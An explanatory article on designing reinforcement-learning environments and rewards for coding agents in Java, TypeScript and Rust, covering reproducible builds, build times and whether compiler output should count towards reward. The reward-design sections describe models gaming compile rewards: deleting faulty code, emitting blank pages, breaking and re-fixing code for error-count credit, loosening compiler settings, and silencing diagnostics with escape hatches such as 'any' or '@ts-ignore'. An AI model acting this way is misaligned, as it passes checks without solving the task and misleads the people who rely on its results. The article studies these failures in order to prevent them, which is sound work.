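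An agent working on such a commit would see errors that it did not cause and that the human fix does not remove. The environment therefore needs the compiler version that the project used at the time. The same applies to Java. The *FreshBrew* upgrades showed that the Java version alone can determine whether a project builds.

TypeScript 7 runs four type-checking processes in parallel by default. Microsoft warns that in rare cases a different number can change the results, because some type checks depend on the order in which the compiler handles files. Setting the number explicitly in the training environment prevents this from causing errors that appear on one machine but not on another.

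Dependencies need the same treatment. A Rust project can record the exact version of each dependency in a lock file, but many libraries have left this file out of their repositories. Without it, Cargo, Rust's build tool, picks the newest compatible versions available on the day of the build, and one of those may not work with the old code. For each task, Xiang and colleagues gave Cargo a copy of the public package index from the time of the original change, so it could choose only versions that existed then. They also separated the dependencies that a whole project shares from those that only one task needs, which reduced each task's storage and build time.

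### How long each check takes

Agents in training may compile the same project thousands of times, so slow checks quickly become expensive. TypeScript has improved most here. Microsoft rewrote its compiler in Go, a language that compiles to fast native code, and released it as TypeScript 7 in July 2026. Microsoft gives these times for full builds of open-source projects:

| Project | TypeScript 6 | TypeScript 7 |
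|---|---|---|
| Sentry | 139.8 s | 15.7 s |
| VS Code | 125.7 s | 10.6 s |
| Bluesky | 24.3 s | 2.8 s |
| Playwright | 12.8 s | 1.47 s |
| tldraw | 11.2 s | 1.46 s |

In *Doing More with Less Tokens*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained agents with reinforcement learning in batches of 128 trajectories, 16 for each of eight tasks. If every trajectory in such a batch built VS Code in full ten times, that would take about 45 hours of machine time with TypeScript 6 and less than four with TypeScript 7.

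Many of those checks would not need a full build. The compiler can save the results of one check and redo only the work that an edit affects. Microsoft (2025) reported that this made rebuilds after small changes in large projects nearly instantaneous. Memory use has fallen much less than build time, and VS Code's build still uses 4.2 GB, down from 5.2 GB. Memory could therefore limit how many environments a machine can run at once, so builders may want fewer parallel checking processes in each one.

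Some projects can't switch to TypeScript 7 yet because it has no programming interface, so tools that call the compiler directly, such as the style checker typescript-eslint, still need version 6. Microsoft says nearly all code that compiles cleanly under version 6, without the setting that hides warnings about outdated features, should compile identically under version 7. A builder could run both compilers on the starting code and on the human fix, then use the faster one if the results match.

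Rust has had no comparable speedup. *Why TypeScript 7.0 Was Rewritten in Go*, an essay that recommends Go for work with agents, describes builds of several minutes as routine for large Rust and C++ projects. At three minutes each, 50 builds would take two and a half hours. `cargo check` is faster than a full build because it checks the code without producing an executable. An environment can compile dependencies in advance, offer `cargo check` while the agent is editing, and reserve full builds for running tests.

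### Should every intermediate state compile?

An environment could reject any edit that leaves the project broken. This would stop errors from piling up, but it would also rule out the unfinished changes that Trellis tolerates, as well as large rewrites such as the port of Bun.

In experiments in early 2026, Cursor set hundreds of agents to build a web browser from scratch. The agents pushed changes to one shared branch for close to a week and wrote over a million lines of code. Lin, the engineer in charge, discussed the browser in the interview *Wilson Lin on FastRender* (Willison, 2026). *FastRender*, a set of notes on the project, gives the language as Rust and reports about 2,000 agents running at once and more than 30,000 commits.

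Lin found that work stalled when every change had to be fully correct. At the project's peak, the agents made about 1,000 commits an hour. Checking them one at a time would have left 3.6 seconds for each, which is very little for a Rust project of that size. Lin instead accepted a small, steady rate of errors, expecting agents to periodically repair a separate copy of the code, the "green" branch, until it was clean.

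Lin reports that the result was almost entirely runnable, though Cursor did not intend the browser for outside use and expected flaws in the code. The account comes from the company that built the system and includes no controlled comparison of strict and relaxed rules.

In another experiment, Cursor moved its own code between interface frameworks, from Solid to React. The work took over three weeks, with about 266,000 additions and 193,000 deletions. The result passed Cursor's automated checks but still needed careful review. An agent probably could not make a change of that size if the project had to compile after every edit.

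A single agent in a training environment has no colleagues waiting for its code, so it has even less reason than a developer on a team to keep every intermediate state compiling. It makes more sense to require a successful build when the agent submits its patch, and to let it run the compiler at any time before then. Requiring every intermediate state to compile would also remove much of the practice in repairing compile errors that the environment is supposed to provide.

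### Does Python training carry over?

Training sets still contain more Python than anything else. Li and colleagues used 640 tasks, with 352 in Python, 38 in Java, and 50 each in Rust, Go, PHP, C/C++ and JavaScript/TypeScript. After training, the largest of their three models, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, improved from 57.2% to 60.6% on the Python issues in SWE-bench Verified and from 40.3% to 45.0% on SWE-bench Multilingual. Li and colleagues did not try another mix, so their results can't show whether more Java or Rust tasks would have helped.

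Some skills do transfer from Python to other languages. *From SWE-ZERO to SWE-HERO* (Ludwig, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) describes SWE-HERO, a 32-billion-parameter model trained only on Python tasks. It was trained first on 300,000 trajectories in which an agent could read and edit code but not run it, then on 13,000 trajectories with normal execution. The model resolved 44.1% of SWE-bench Multilingual, which contains no Python, compared with 30.8% for a version trained only on the 13,000 trajectories with execution.

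The first stage does not need a working container, which is the hardest part of an environment to build. Ludwig and colleagues collected more than 180,000 tasks, but only 13,500 came with one. An agent can still practice reading and editing projects that will not build, which environment builders usually have to discard. This could be especially useful for compiled languages, though trajectories from this stage cannot teach an agent to use diagnostics because they contain none. Ludwig and colleagues even banned mypy in this stage.

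Their other results hint at what the Python training left out. They tested several models on SWE-bench Multilingual with and without the ability to run code:

| Model | Resolved without execution | Resolved with execution |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 57.2% | 74.1% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 50.7% | 64.3% |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 44.3% | 54.7% |
| SWE-HERO 32B | 42.2% | 44.1% |

Running code, which includes compiling and testing, added 10 to 17 percentage points for the general models but only 1.9 for SWE-HERO, which gained 4.5 points on Python issues. SWE-HERO may have learned from Python how to find and change the right code, but not how to use the build tools and error messages of other languages. The experiment wasn't designed to test this, and SWE-HERO also starts from an older model than the others, which could also explain its smaller gain.

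### Adding other languages and failed attempts

Ahmad, Ludwig and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-SWE-TRACES*, tested the value of other languages more directly. They collected 207,489 trajectories in nine languages, including 48,179 in Python, 36,897 in TypeScript, 21,735 in Rust and 13,176 in Java. They then fine-tuned a model with 30 billion parameters on different parts of the collection. These are the results when the model worked without writing out its reasoning first:

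| Training data | SWE-bench Verified (Python) | SWE-bench Multilingual |
|---|---|---|
| Python trajectories only | 58.6% | 43.1% |
| Resolved trajectories only | 57.7% | 49.6% |
| All trajectories | 59.8% | 57.1% |

Adding the other languages raised the multilingual score by 14 points but the Python score by only 1.2, which suggests that most of the multilingual gain came from training on those languages. Some of it could still come from having more data, because the full collection is more than four times the size of the Python part. The published results do not separate Rust, Java and TypeScript, so the benefit for each is unknown.

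Training should also include the harness in which builders expect the agent to work, because a model trained in one harness tends to do worse in another. Results can differ even when training covers both harnesses. Ahmad and colleagues trained a model on all the trajectories they recorded in SWE-agent and OpenHands, and it resolved 57.1% of the multilingual tasks in SWE-agent but 48.4% in OpenHands, where it got stuck in loops in 5–10% of cases and used up its turns.

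Fewer than a third of the trajectories had resolved their issue, but keeping the unresolved ones raised the multilingual score by 7.5 points and the Python score by 2.1. The larger amount of data may also explain part of this gain. In a compiled language, an attempt that fails its tests may still contain several good repairs of compile errors, and a filter that keeps only resolved attempts discards them.

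However, Ahmad and colleagues had already removed trajectories that reached the turn limit, produced no patch, edited the tests or repeatedly misused the tools, so the data would not include an agent stuck on a compile error until its turns ran out. Nobody seems to have tested whether training on such loops would teach a model to escape them or to repeat them.

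## Should compiler output count towards the reward?

Requiring code to compile before it can earn a reward seems to work better than rewarding the compile itself. Models trained only to make code compile learned to delete the faulty code or produce blank web pages. Partial credit for compiling might help an agent that almost never passes the tests, but in the most relevant experiment it barely changed the number of correct repairs. Nobody seems to have compared compile rewards with test rewards by training the same agent on real issues in Java, TypeScript or Rust.

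### Rewards for results and rewards for steps

An outcome reward comes once, at the end of an attempt. With hidden tests, it might be 1 if every required test passes and 0 otherwise. In Java and Rust, this reward already covers compilation, because code that doesn't compile can't pass the tests. A process reward comes during the attempt. For example, the harness could run the compiler after each edit and reward the agent for reducing the number of diagnostics.

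The main attraction of process rewards is that an outcome reward says so little about a long attempt. A common training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), has the model attempt the same task several times and scores each attempt against the others:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group

Training then makes the model more likely to repeat what it did in attempts with a positive advantage, and less likely to repeat what it did in attempts with a negative one. In the basic method, every token in an attempt gets the same advantage, so a pointless file search gets as much credit as the edit that fixed the bug. If all the attempts fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task.

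### Turning diagnostics into a reward

The most explicit proposal for a process reward of this kind comes from Zhang (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Compiler and Language Server Feedback*. The state contains the task, a snapshot of the project and the piece of code that the agent is pointing at. An action is either a query to a tool, such as a request for diagnostics, or a proposed edit. After each action, the software records the tool's answer in a standard format and calculates a score for the new state, called its potential:

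Φ = −w_D × D + w_S × S + w_A × A

D is the number of diagnostics. S, between 0 and 1, measures how far a proposed edit has passed safety checks, such as a preview without conflicts. A, also between 0 and 1, is the tool's confidence that it has found the code the agent meant. The reward for a step is:

r = γ × Φ(after) − Φ(before) − w_E × E

E is 1 if the tool returned an error, such as a conflict when applying the edit, and 0 otherwise. The four w values are fixed weights. The discount γ, which is at most 1, makes later rewards count for less.

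In Zhang's example, an agent previews renaming `load_data` to `read_data`. Diagnostics fall from 5 to 2, safety rises from 0 to 1, and confidence from 0.70 to 0.94. With γ = 1 and weights of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, the reward is 0.5 × 3 + 0.4 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.24 = 1.924. With these weights, removing one diagnostic adds as much to the reward as raising both safety and confidence from zero to their maximum. If nothing improves and the edit causes a conflict, the reward is −0.5.

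Zhang proves that the reward for a step is never negative if the discount is 1, the number of diagnostics does not rise, safety and confidence do not fall, and the tool does not return an error. The proof is simple because no term in the formula can be negative under these conditions. It covers only the sign of the reward, and an agent that deletes faulty code can meet all the conditions.

The reward is also reproducible if the project, the tool and its settings stay the same and the tool always returns the same output for the same request. Researchers can then recalculate rewards from recorded attempts without running the compiler again.

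Zhang gives worked examples but did not train an agent with this reward. The software works with Pyright, a type checker for Python. Zhang recommends adding the process reward to a reward for completing the task.

### A renamed function and twelve errors

Suppose a project compiles cleanly and an agent renames a function that is called in 12 other places. The compiler reports 12 errors. The agent then updates the calls, and the error count returns to zero.

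A reward that counts only decreases in compiler errors gives the agent 0 for the rename and +12 for fixing the callers. The agent could repeat both steps for another +12 without ever working on the issue. A process reward therefore also has to subtract points for new errors.

Potential-based shaping does this by rewarding the change in potential, r = γΦ(after) − Φ(before). Zhang's formula has this form apart from its penalty for tool errors. If the potential is simply minus the number of errors, the steps earn:

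| Step | Errors | Pay for decreases only | Shaping, γ = 1 | Shaping, γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rename the function | 0 → 12 | 0 | −12 | −10.8 |
| Change nothing | 12 → 12 | 0 | 0 | +1.2 |
| Fix the callers | 12 → 0 | +12 | +12 | +12 |
| Simple total | | +12 | 0 | +2.4 |

With γ = 1, the agent gains nothing by repeating the cycle. With γ = 0.9, it earns 1.2 for each step it does nothing while the code is broken, because 0.9 × (−12) + 12 = 1.2. This is harmless if the training method also discounts later rewards. The second reward then counts for 0.9 of its value and the third for 0.81, so breaking the code, waiting one step and fixing it earns −10.8 + 1.08 + 9.72 = 0 in total. But if the method adds up the rewards without discounting, the agent can earn another 12 by waiting for ten steps. The discount in the formula therefore has to match the one in training.

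A one-time bonus for reaching a clean build would also stop the agent from collecting the same reward repeatedly. However, *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) points out that such bonuses can still change which attempts a model prefers. By contrast, Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that adding potential-based shaping to a reward doesn't change which behavior is best.

*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) explains that, in attempts of limited length, this guarantee requires the potential to be zero at the end. If an attempt ends with 12 errors, the last step has to give back the 12 points that the agent lost. Otherwise the total depends on how many errors remain, which amounts to partial credit for compiling. Zhang's formula doesn't include this final correction, so a trainer would have to add it.

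With the correction and γ = 1, the shaping rewards in every attempt at a task add up to the same total, because all the attempts start from the same code. GRPO subtracts the group average, so if it uses only each attempt's total reward, the shaping cancels out. Shaping can help only if the training method gives separate credit to individual steps. *HarnessMDP* (2026) proves the guarantee for software that controls language-model agents, but its experiments set the potential to zero throughout and reward only the final result.

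### Why error counts mislead

Potential-based shaping stops an agent from gaining reward by repeatedly introducing and fixing the same errors, but it doesn't make the error count a good measure of progress. If one rename causes 12 errors, restoring the old name earns 12 points for a one-line change, whereas solving a difficult borrow conflict might earn one. A correct repair can even lower the reward, as when fixing one type error reveals three borrow errors and earns −2.

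Deleting code is a more serious problem. In the example, the agent could delete the 12 calls and earn the same 12 points as for updating them. The guarantee helps only if deleting the calls earns a lower outcome reward, which depends on whether the hidden tests use the deleted code.

A simpler potential, 0 if the project compiles and −1 if it doesn't, would stop error cascades from inflating the reward. But it would give no credit for partial progress, and an agent could still earn reward by deleting the code that doesn't compile.

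The agent might also change what the compiler checks. Zhang's method gives no credit for a change in the error count when the scope of the check has changed, so an agent can't earn points by checking the whole project first and then a single clean file. But the agent might still earn points by excluding a broken file in the project's settings and then running the same check. Zhang's software records a fingerprint of the configuration with each result. The reward formula doesn't use the fingerprint, but a trainer could refuse to compare two results whose fingerprints differ.

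### Escape hatches

An agent can also satisfy a compiler without deleting anything. Each language has features that let code compile without solving the problem behind the diagnostic, and all of them have legitimate uses:

| Language | Escape hatch | Effect | Legitimate use |
|---|---|---|---|
| TypeScript | `any` | Turns off most type checks on a value | Code that is still moving from JavaScript |
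| TypeScript | `@ts-ignore`, `@ts-expect-error` | Hides errors on the next line | A known mistake in a library's types |
| TypeScript | Looser compiler settings | Removes checks across the project | Adding types to an old project in stages |
| Rust | `unsafe` | Permits operations that the compiler can't verify | Calling a C library |
| Rust | Needless `clone()` | Copies a value to avoid a borrow conflict | None, though many copies are necessary |
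| Rust | `todo!()` | Fits any return type but crashes when it runs | Marking unfinished work during a large change |
| Java | Unchecked cast | Makes the compiler trust a claim about, say, a list's contents | Using a library written before Java had generic types |

Some edits that remove a compiler error only postpone the failure until the program runs. Java doesn't keep the element type of a list at runtime, so an unchecked cast to a list of strings succeeds even if the list contains numbers. The program crashes later, when it tries to use one of them as a string. In Rust, adding a `clone()` can cause a silent error if the program changes the copy when it should change the original.

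A fixed penalty for every escape hatch would penalize legitimate uses. *TRACTOR Benchmark for Evaluating C to Rust Translators* (2026) gives an example with Clippy, a style checker that warns when code contains a hard-coded approximation of a constant such as pi. A translation may need exactly that value to reproduce the C program's output, so silencing the warning with an attribute is reasonable. Some translations, however, silence whole categories of warnings across a project, and the benchmark's automatic score can't distinguish the two cases.

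How unsafe code is counted also matters. *Documentation-Guided Agentic Codebase Migration from C to Rust* (2026) gives its agents a tool that searches each file for the word "unsafe", so the tool also counts the word in comments. *Beyond Source Code* (2026) uses the compiler's representation of the program to count unsafe blocks and the lines inside them. Counting lines also helps because an agent could otherwise improve its score by merging small blocks into a large one.

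### How often agents use them

The best counts come from TypeScript. *Mining Type Constructs Using Patterns in AI-Generated Code* (Lee, Ul Hassan and Hindle, 2026) compared 545 pull requests by agents with 269 by people, all of which involved changes to types. Agents added an average of 2.16 uses of `any` per pull request, while people added 0.24. Agents also used more type assertions, which tell the compiler to treat a value as a given type, and more non-null assertions, which tell it that a value is not null or undefined.

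Cursor added about 2.5 uses of `any` for each one it removed, and OpenAI Codex about 2.3, but GitHub Copilot removed more than it added. The data dates from 2025, so current agents may behave differently. The averages are per pull request, not per line, so they would partly reflect any difference in pull request size. They also can't show how many uses were attempts to silence an error.

Lee and colleagues also report that maintainers accepted 45.8% of the agents' pull requests and 25.3% of the human ones, and they worry that type problems are slipping through. These figures don't show that reviewers preferred the agents' code, because maintainers also rejected 42.6% of the agents' pull requests and 2.6% of the human ones. If these rates share the same totals, nearly three-quarters of the human pull requests had no decision yet, and among pull requests with a decision, maintainers accepted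 about 52% of the agents' and 91% of the human ones.

### Suppressions that belong in the code

Sometimes an agent should suppress an error. *AGENTICTYPER* (Pohle, 2026) describes a system that adds type checking to old JavaScript projects without changing how the code behaves. Agents running Claude Sonnet 4.5 add type annotations inside comments. If they can't fix an error without changing the program's behavior, they add `@ts-expect-error` with an explanation, and mark real bugs for a person to review.

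Pohle tested the system on two company projects with 81,000 lines of code and 633 type errors. It dealt with all the errors in about 20 minutes for $25. An experienced developer had previously needed a working day. The agents added 383 necessary suppressions and 26 avoidable ones. In some avoidable cases, an agent suppressed the same bug in several places instead of once at its source. A reward that penalized every suppression would have mostly penalized correct work.

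After each edit, the system converts the code to plain JavaScript and compares the result with the original version to check that behavior stays the same. The conversion removes type annotations, so any remaining difference could affect the running program, and the system warns the agent if it finds one. This check would catch an agent that deleted a faulty call, even in a project with no tests.

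The check is less useful when an agent has to fix a bug or add a feature, because the JavaScript is supposed to change. It also can't show whether a suppression was necessary, because suppressing an error and fixing its type both leave the JavaScript unchanged. A training environment could still use it for tasks that involve only types.

### What models learn from compile rewards

The clearest result on compile rewards comes from C++. *CCrepairBench* (Sun, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5 1.5B, a very small model, to repair short programs that didn't compile. A larger model classified each repair as genuine or as one that deleted the faulty code, changed too much or failed to fix the error. In the main setup, a genuine repair earned a reward of 0.5, plus another 0.5 if it compiled. Any other repair earned nothing, even if it compiled.

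| Training | Repairs that compile | Genuine repairs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.9% | 49.9% |
| Imitating repairs by a larger model | 75.2% | 62.1% |
| Judge and compiler | 81.9% | 70.8% |
| Compiler only | 97.0% | 0.9% |

When the compiler was the only source of reward, the model got nearly all the code to compile but repaired almost none of it. 96% of its successful compiles came from deleting code. Judged by compile rate alone, it was the best of the four models.

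The figures for genuine repairs depend on the same judge that supplied the reward, so the trained model may have learned some of the judge's preferences. In a test on 100 repairs, the judge agreed with human experts about as well as the experts agreed with each other, but neither score was high (0.602 and 0.592, where 1 is perfect agreement). That uncertainty can't explain a fall from 49.9% to 0.9%.

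A compile-only reward also failed to improve a larger agent, though the failure was less dramatic. In *Signal Reshaping for GRPO in Weak-Feedback Agentic Code Repair*, Li, Su and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-Coder 30B on 1,110 broken C and C++ builds from a company's internal system. The agent could explore the project, edit files and compile as it worked. When only compilation earned a reward, the compile rate rose quickly and then fell back, while the share of correct repairs stayed flat or fell slightly.

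The experiment closest to TypeScript is *BoT-GRPO* (Yang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), which trained a 3-billion-parameter model to write web pages in React, a JavaScript library for user interfaces. The reward depended on whether the code compiled and on warnings from ESLint, a tool that checks code for likely mistakes. With these signals alone, about 74% of the pages compiled, but the model had learned to write a minimal page with a broken or repetitive body, which appeared blank in the browser. Training worked once the researchers added a language model that judged from the code whether it did what the user had asked. "Compiles" here means that a tool could convert the code and a browser could display it, so the result provides little evidence about type errors.

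Yang and colleagues also used the location of each diagnostic to penalize specific tokens, in addition to giving a reward for the whole page. Tokens on a faulty line received a penalty, and tokens up to three lines away received smaller ones. With these penalties, the compile rate passed 80% by step 40 of training, compared with about step 90 for ordinary GRPO. The compiler's share of the improvement is unclear because the penalties also depended on which lines the judge chose as the worst, and the researchers ran each setup only once. The penalties are not potential-based, and Yang and colleagues instead recommend keeping them small compared with the reward for the whole page.

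One result seems to favor rewards that don't run the code. In *Beyond Execution*, Ouyang, Qian and colleagues (2026) trained two diffusion models to write short Python programs. Diffusion models refine a whole program over several passes instead of writing it from start to finish. One of the two, DiffuCoder, solved 67.1% of the HumanEval exercises after training with scores from Pylint, a tool that looks for likely mistakes without running the code, and 53.9% after training with tests. On the harder LiveCodeBench problems, the figures were 15.5% and 14.9%.

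Ouyang and colleagues explain that the model passed so few tests during training that the test reward stayed close to zero. But rewarding the model only for producing code in the right format also raised its HumanEval score to 65.2%, so Pylint's analysis may have contributed little. The model scored lower with a reward for valid syntax (52.0% on HumanEval and 7.3% on LiveCodeBench) than with the test reward. This experiment is better evidence that test rewards fail when the model passes almost no tests than that static checks can replace those rewards.

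### The case for partial credit

Partial credit for compiling gives the model something to learn from when no attempt passes the tests. Suppose GRPO compares eight attempts at a task, and four of them compile but all eight fail the tests. With test rewards alone, every advantage is zero. If compiling earns 0.5, the mean reward and the standard deviation are both 0.25, so the attempts that compile get an advantage of +1 and the others get −1.

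Reducing the credit from 0.5 to 0.01 doesn't weaken this effect, because the average and standard deviation both become 0.005 and the advantages are still +1 and −1. A trainer therefore can't make compile credit safe on the hardest tasks just by making it small. If two of the four attempts compiled because the agent deleted code, training reinforces those deletions as strongly as it would reinforce honest attempts.

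The size of the reward for compiling matters once an attempt passes the tests. Suppose one attempt passes, three only compile and four don't compile. If passing earns 1 and only compiling earns 0.5, the average reward is 0.31, so training still encourages the attempts that only compiled because they score above average. If only compiling earns 0.1, the average is 0.16, and training discourages them.

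Li and colleagues tested half credit directly. They had no tests, so another model compared each patch with the developers' own repair. Under one reward, a patch earned 1 if it compiled and was correct, and otherwise 0. Under the other, a patch that compiled but was wrong earned 0.5. Both runs continued from the same partly trained model, as did a third run that added scores for individual steps. These are the results on 400 test tasks:

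| Reward | Compiles | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| All or nothing | 84.3% | 47.5% |
| Half credit for compiling | 86.3% | 48.0% |
| Half credit and step scores | 89.8% | 53.0% |

Half credit produced only two more correct repairs than the all-or-nothing reward, which could easily be due to chance. Li and colleagues argue that half credit also made training more stable, since the agent with the all-or-nothing reward became worse at editing files and more often failed to finish normally. But both runs started from a model already trained with half credit, so the experiment doesn't show whether an all-or-nothing reward would have worked from the beginning.

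The step scores made a bigger difference, producing 20 more correct repairs than half credit alone. They also cut the average attempt from 23.5 steps to 17. A model given the whole attempt scored each step on whether it moved towards the right repair and produced new information. Steps that ran the compiler started with a higher score, and steps that reread the same file started with a lower one. The scores only changed how strongly training adjusted the agent's behavior at each step and did not add to the reward, so the agent couldn't increase its reward by compiling repeatedly.

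A language-model judge helps against escape hatches but doesn't catch them all. Li and colleagues also had people check 400 of their judge's decisions, who agreed with 360 of them. Of the 24 patches that the judge wrongly accepted, 11 hid the diagnostic without fixing its cause.

### The case against it

A model that gets partial credit may learn only the easier part of a task. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) trained models to satisfy two constraints and gave half credit for each. If one constraint was much easier at the start, the model sometimes learned only that one, while an all-or-nothing reward could teach both. In other cases, partial credit quickly taught both constraints where the all-or-nothing reward had failed. Compiling is usually easier than passing the tests, so either result seems possible for coding agents. The comparison isn't exact, because code has to compile before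 it can pass the tests, whereas a model could satisfy either of the paper's constraints without the other.

The scale can also give too much credit to code that fails the tests. *SecureCodeRL* (2026) gives a Python program 0.2 for valid syntax, and raises this to 0.4 if it runs without crashing and 0.6 if it prints anything. Only the remaining 0.4 depends on the tests, so a program that prints one meaningless word gets more than half of the maximum. By contrast, *Towards Reliable C-to-Rust Translation with Rule-Guided Reasoning and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives −1 to any translation that passes no tests, whether or not it compiles. If a translation passes any tests, its reward is the share it passes.

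Partial credit for tests is harder to exploit because an empty program passes few of them, but it may not help much. In *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026), partial credit made the reward smoother but did not raise the final share of problems solved.

For real issues, the hidden tests should probably supply most of the reward, and a successful compile should be a requirement. If no attempt at a task passes, an easier task or some training on successful examples would give the model something to learn from without rewarding code that merely compiles. A trainer who still wants to reward compilation could do so only early in training, and not for patches that delete the failing code or add unexplained escape hatches.

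For TypeScript, the reward needs to explicitly require that the code passes the type check, because tests can often run despite type errors. The grader can run the project's own type check alongside the hidden tests. It should use the compiler settings from the original project so that the agent can't loosen them. It can also compare the agent's escape hatches with those in the human fix and send unusual patches to a judge.

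Hidden tests need protection too. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a training setup that graded each patch in a separate environment, so that changes the agent made to its own environment couldn't carry over directly. The developers also removed project history that might reveal the solution. A second model then examined every patch that passed, and any it classified as cheating earned no reward.
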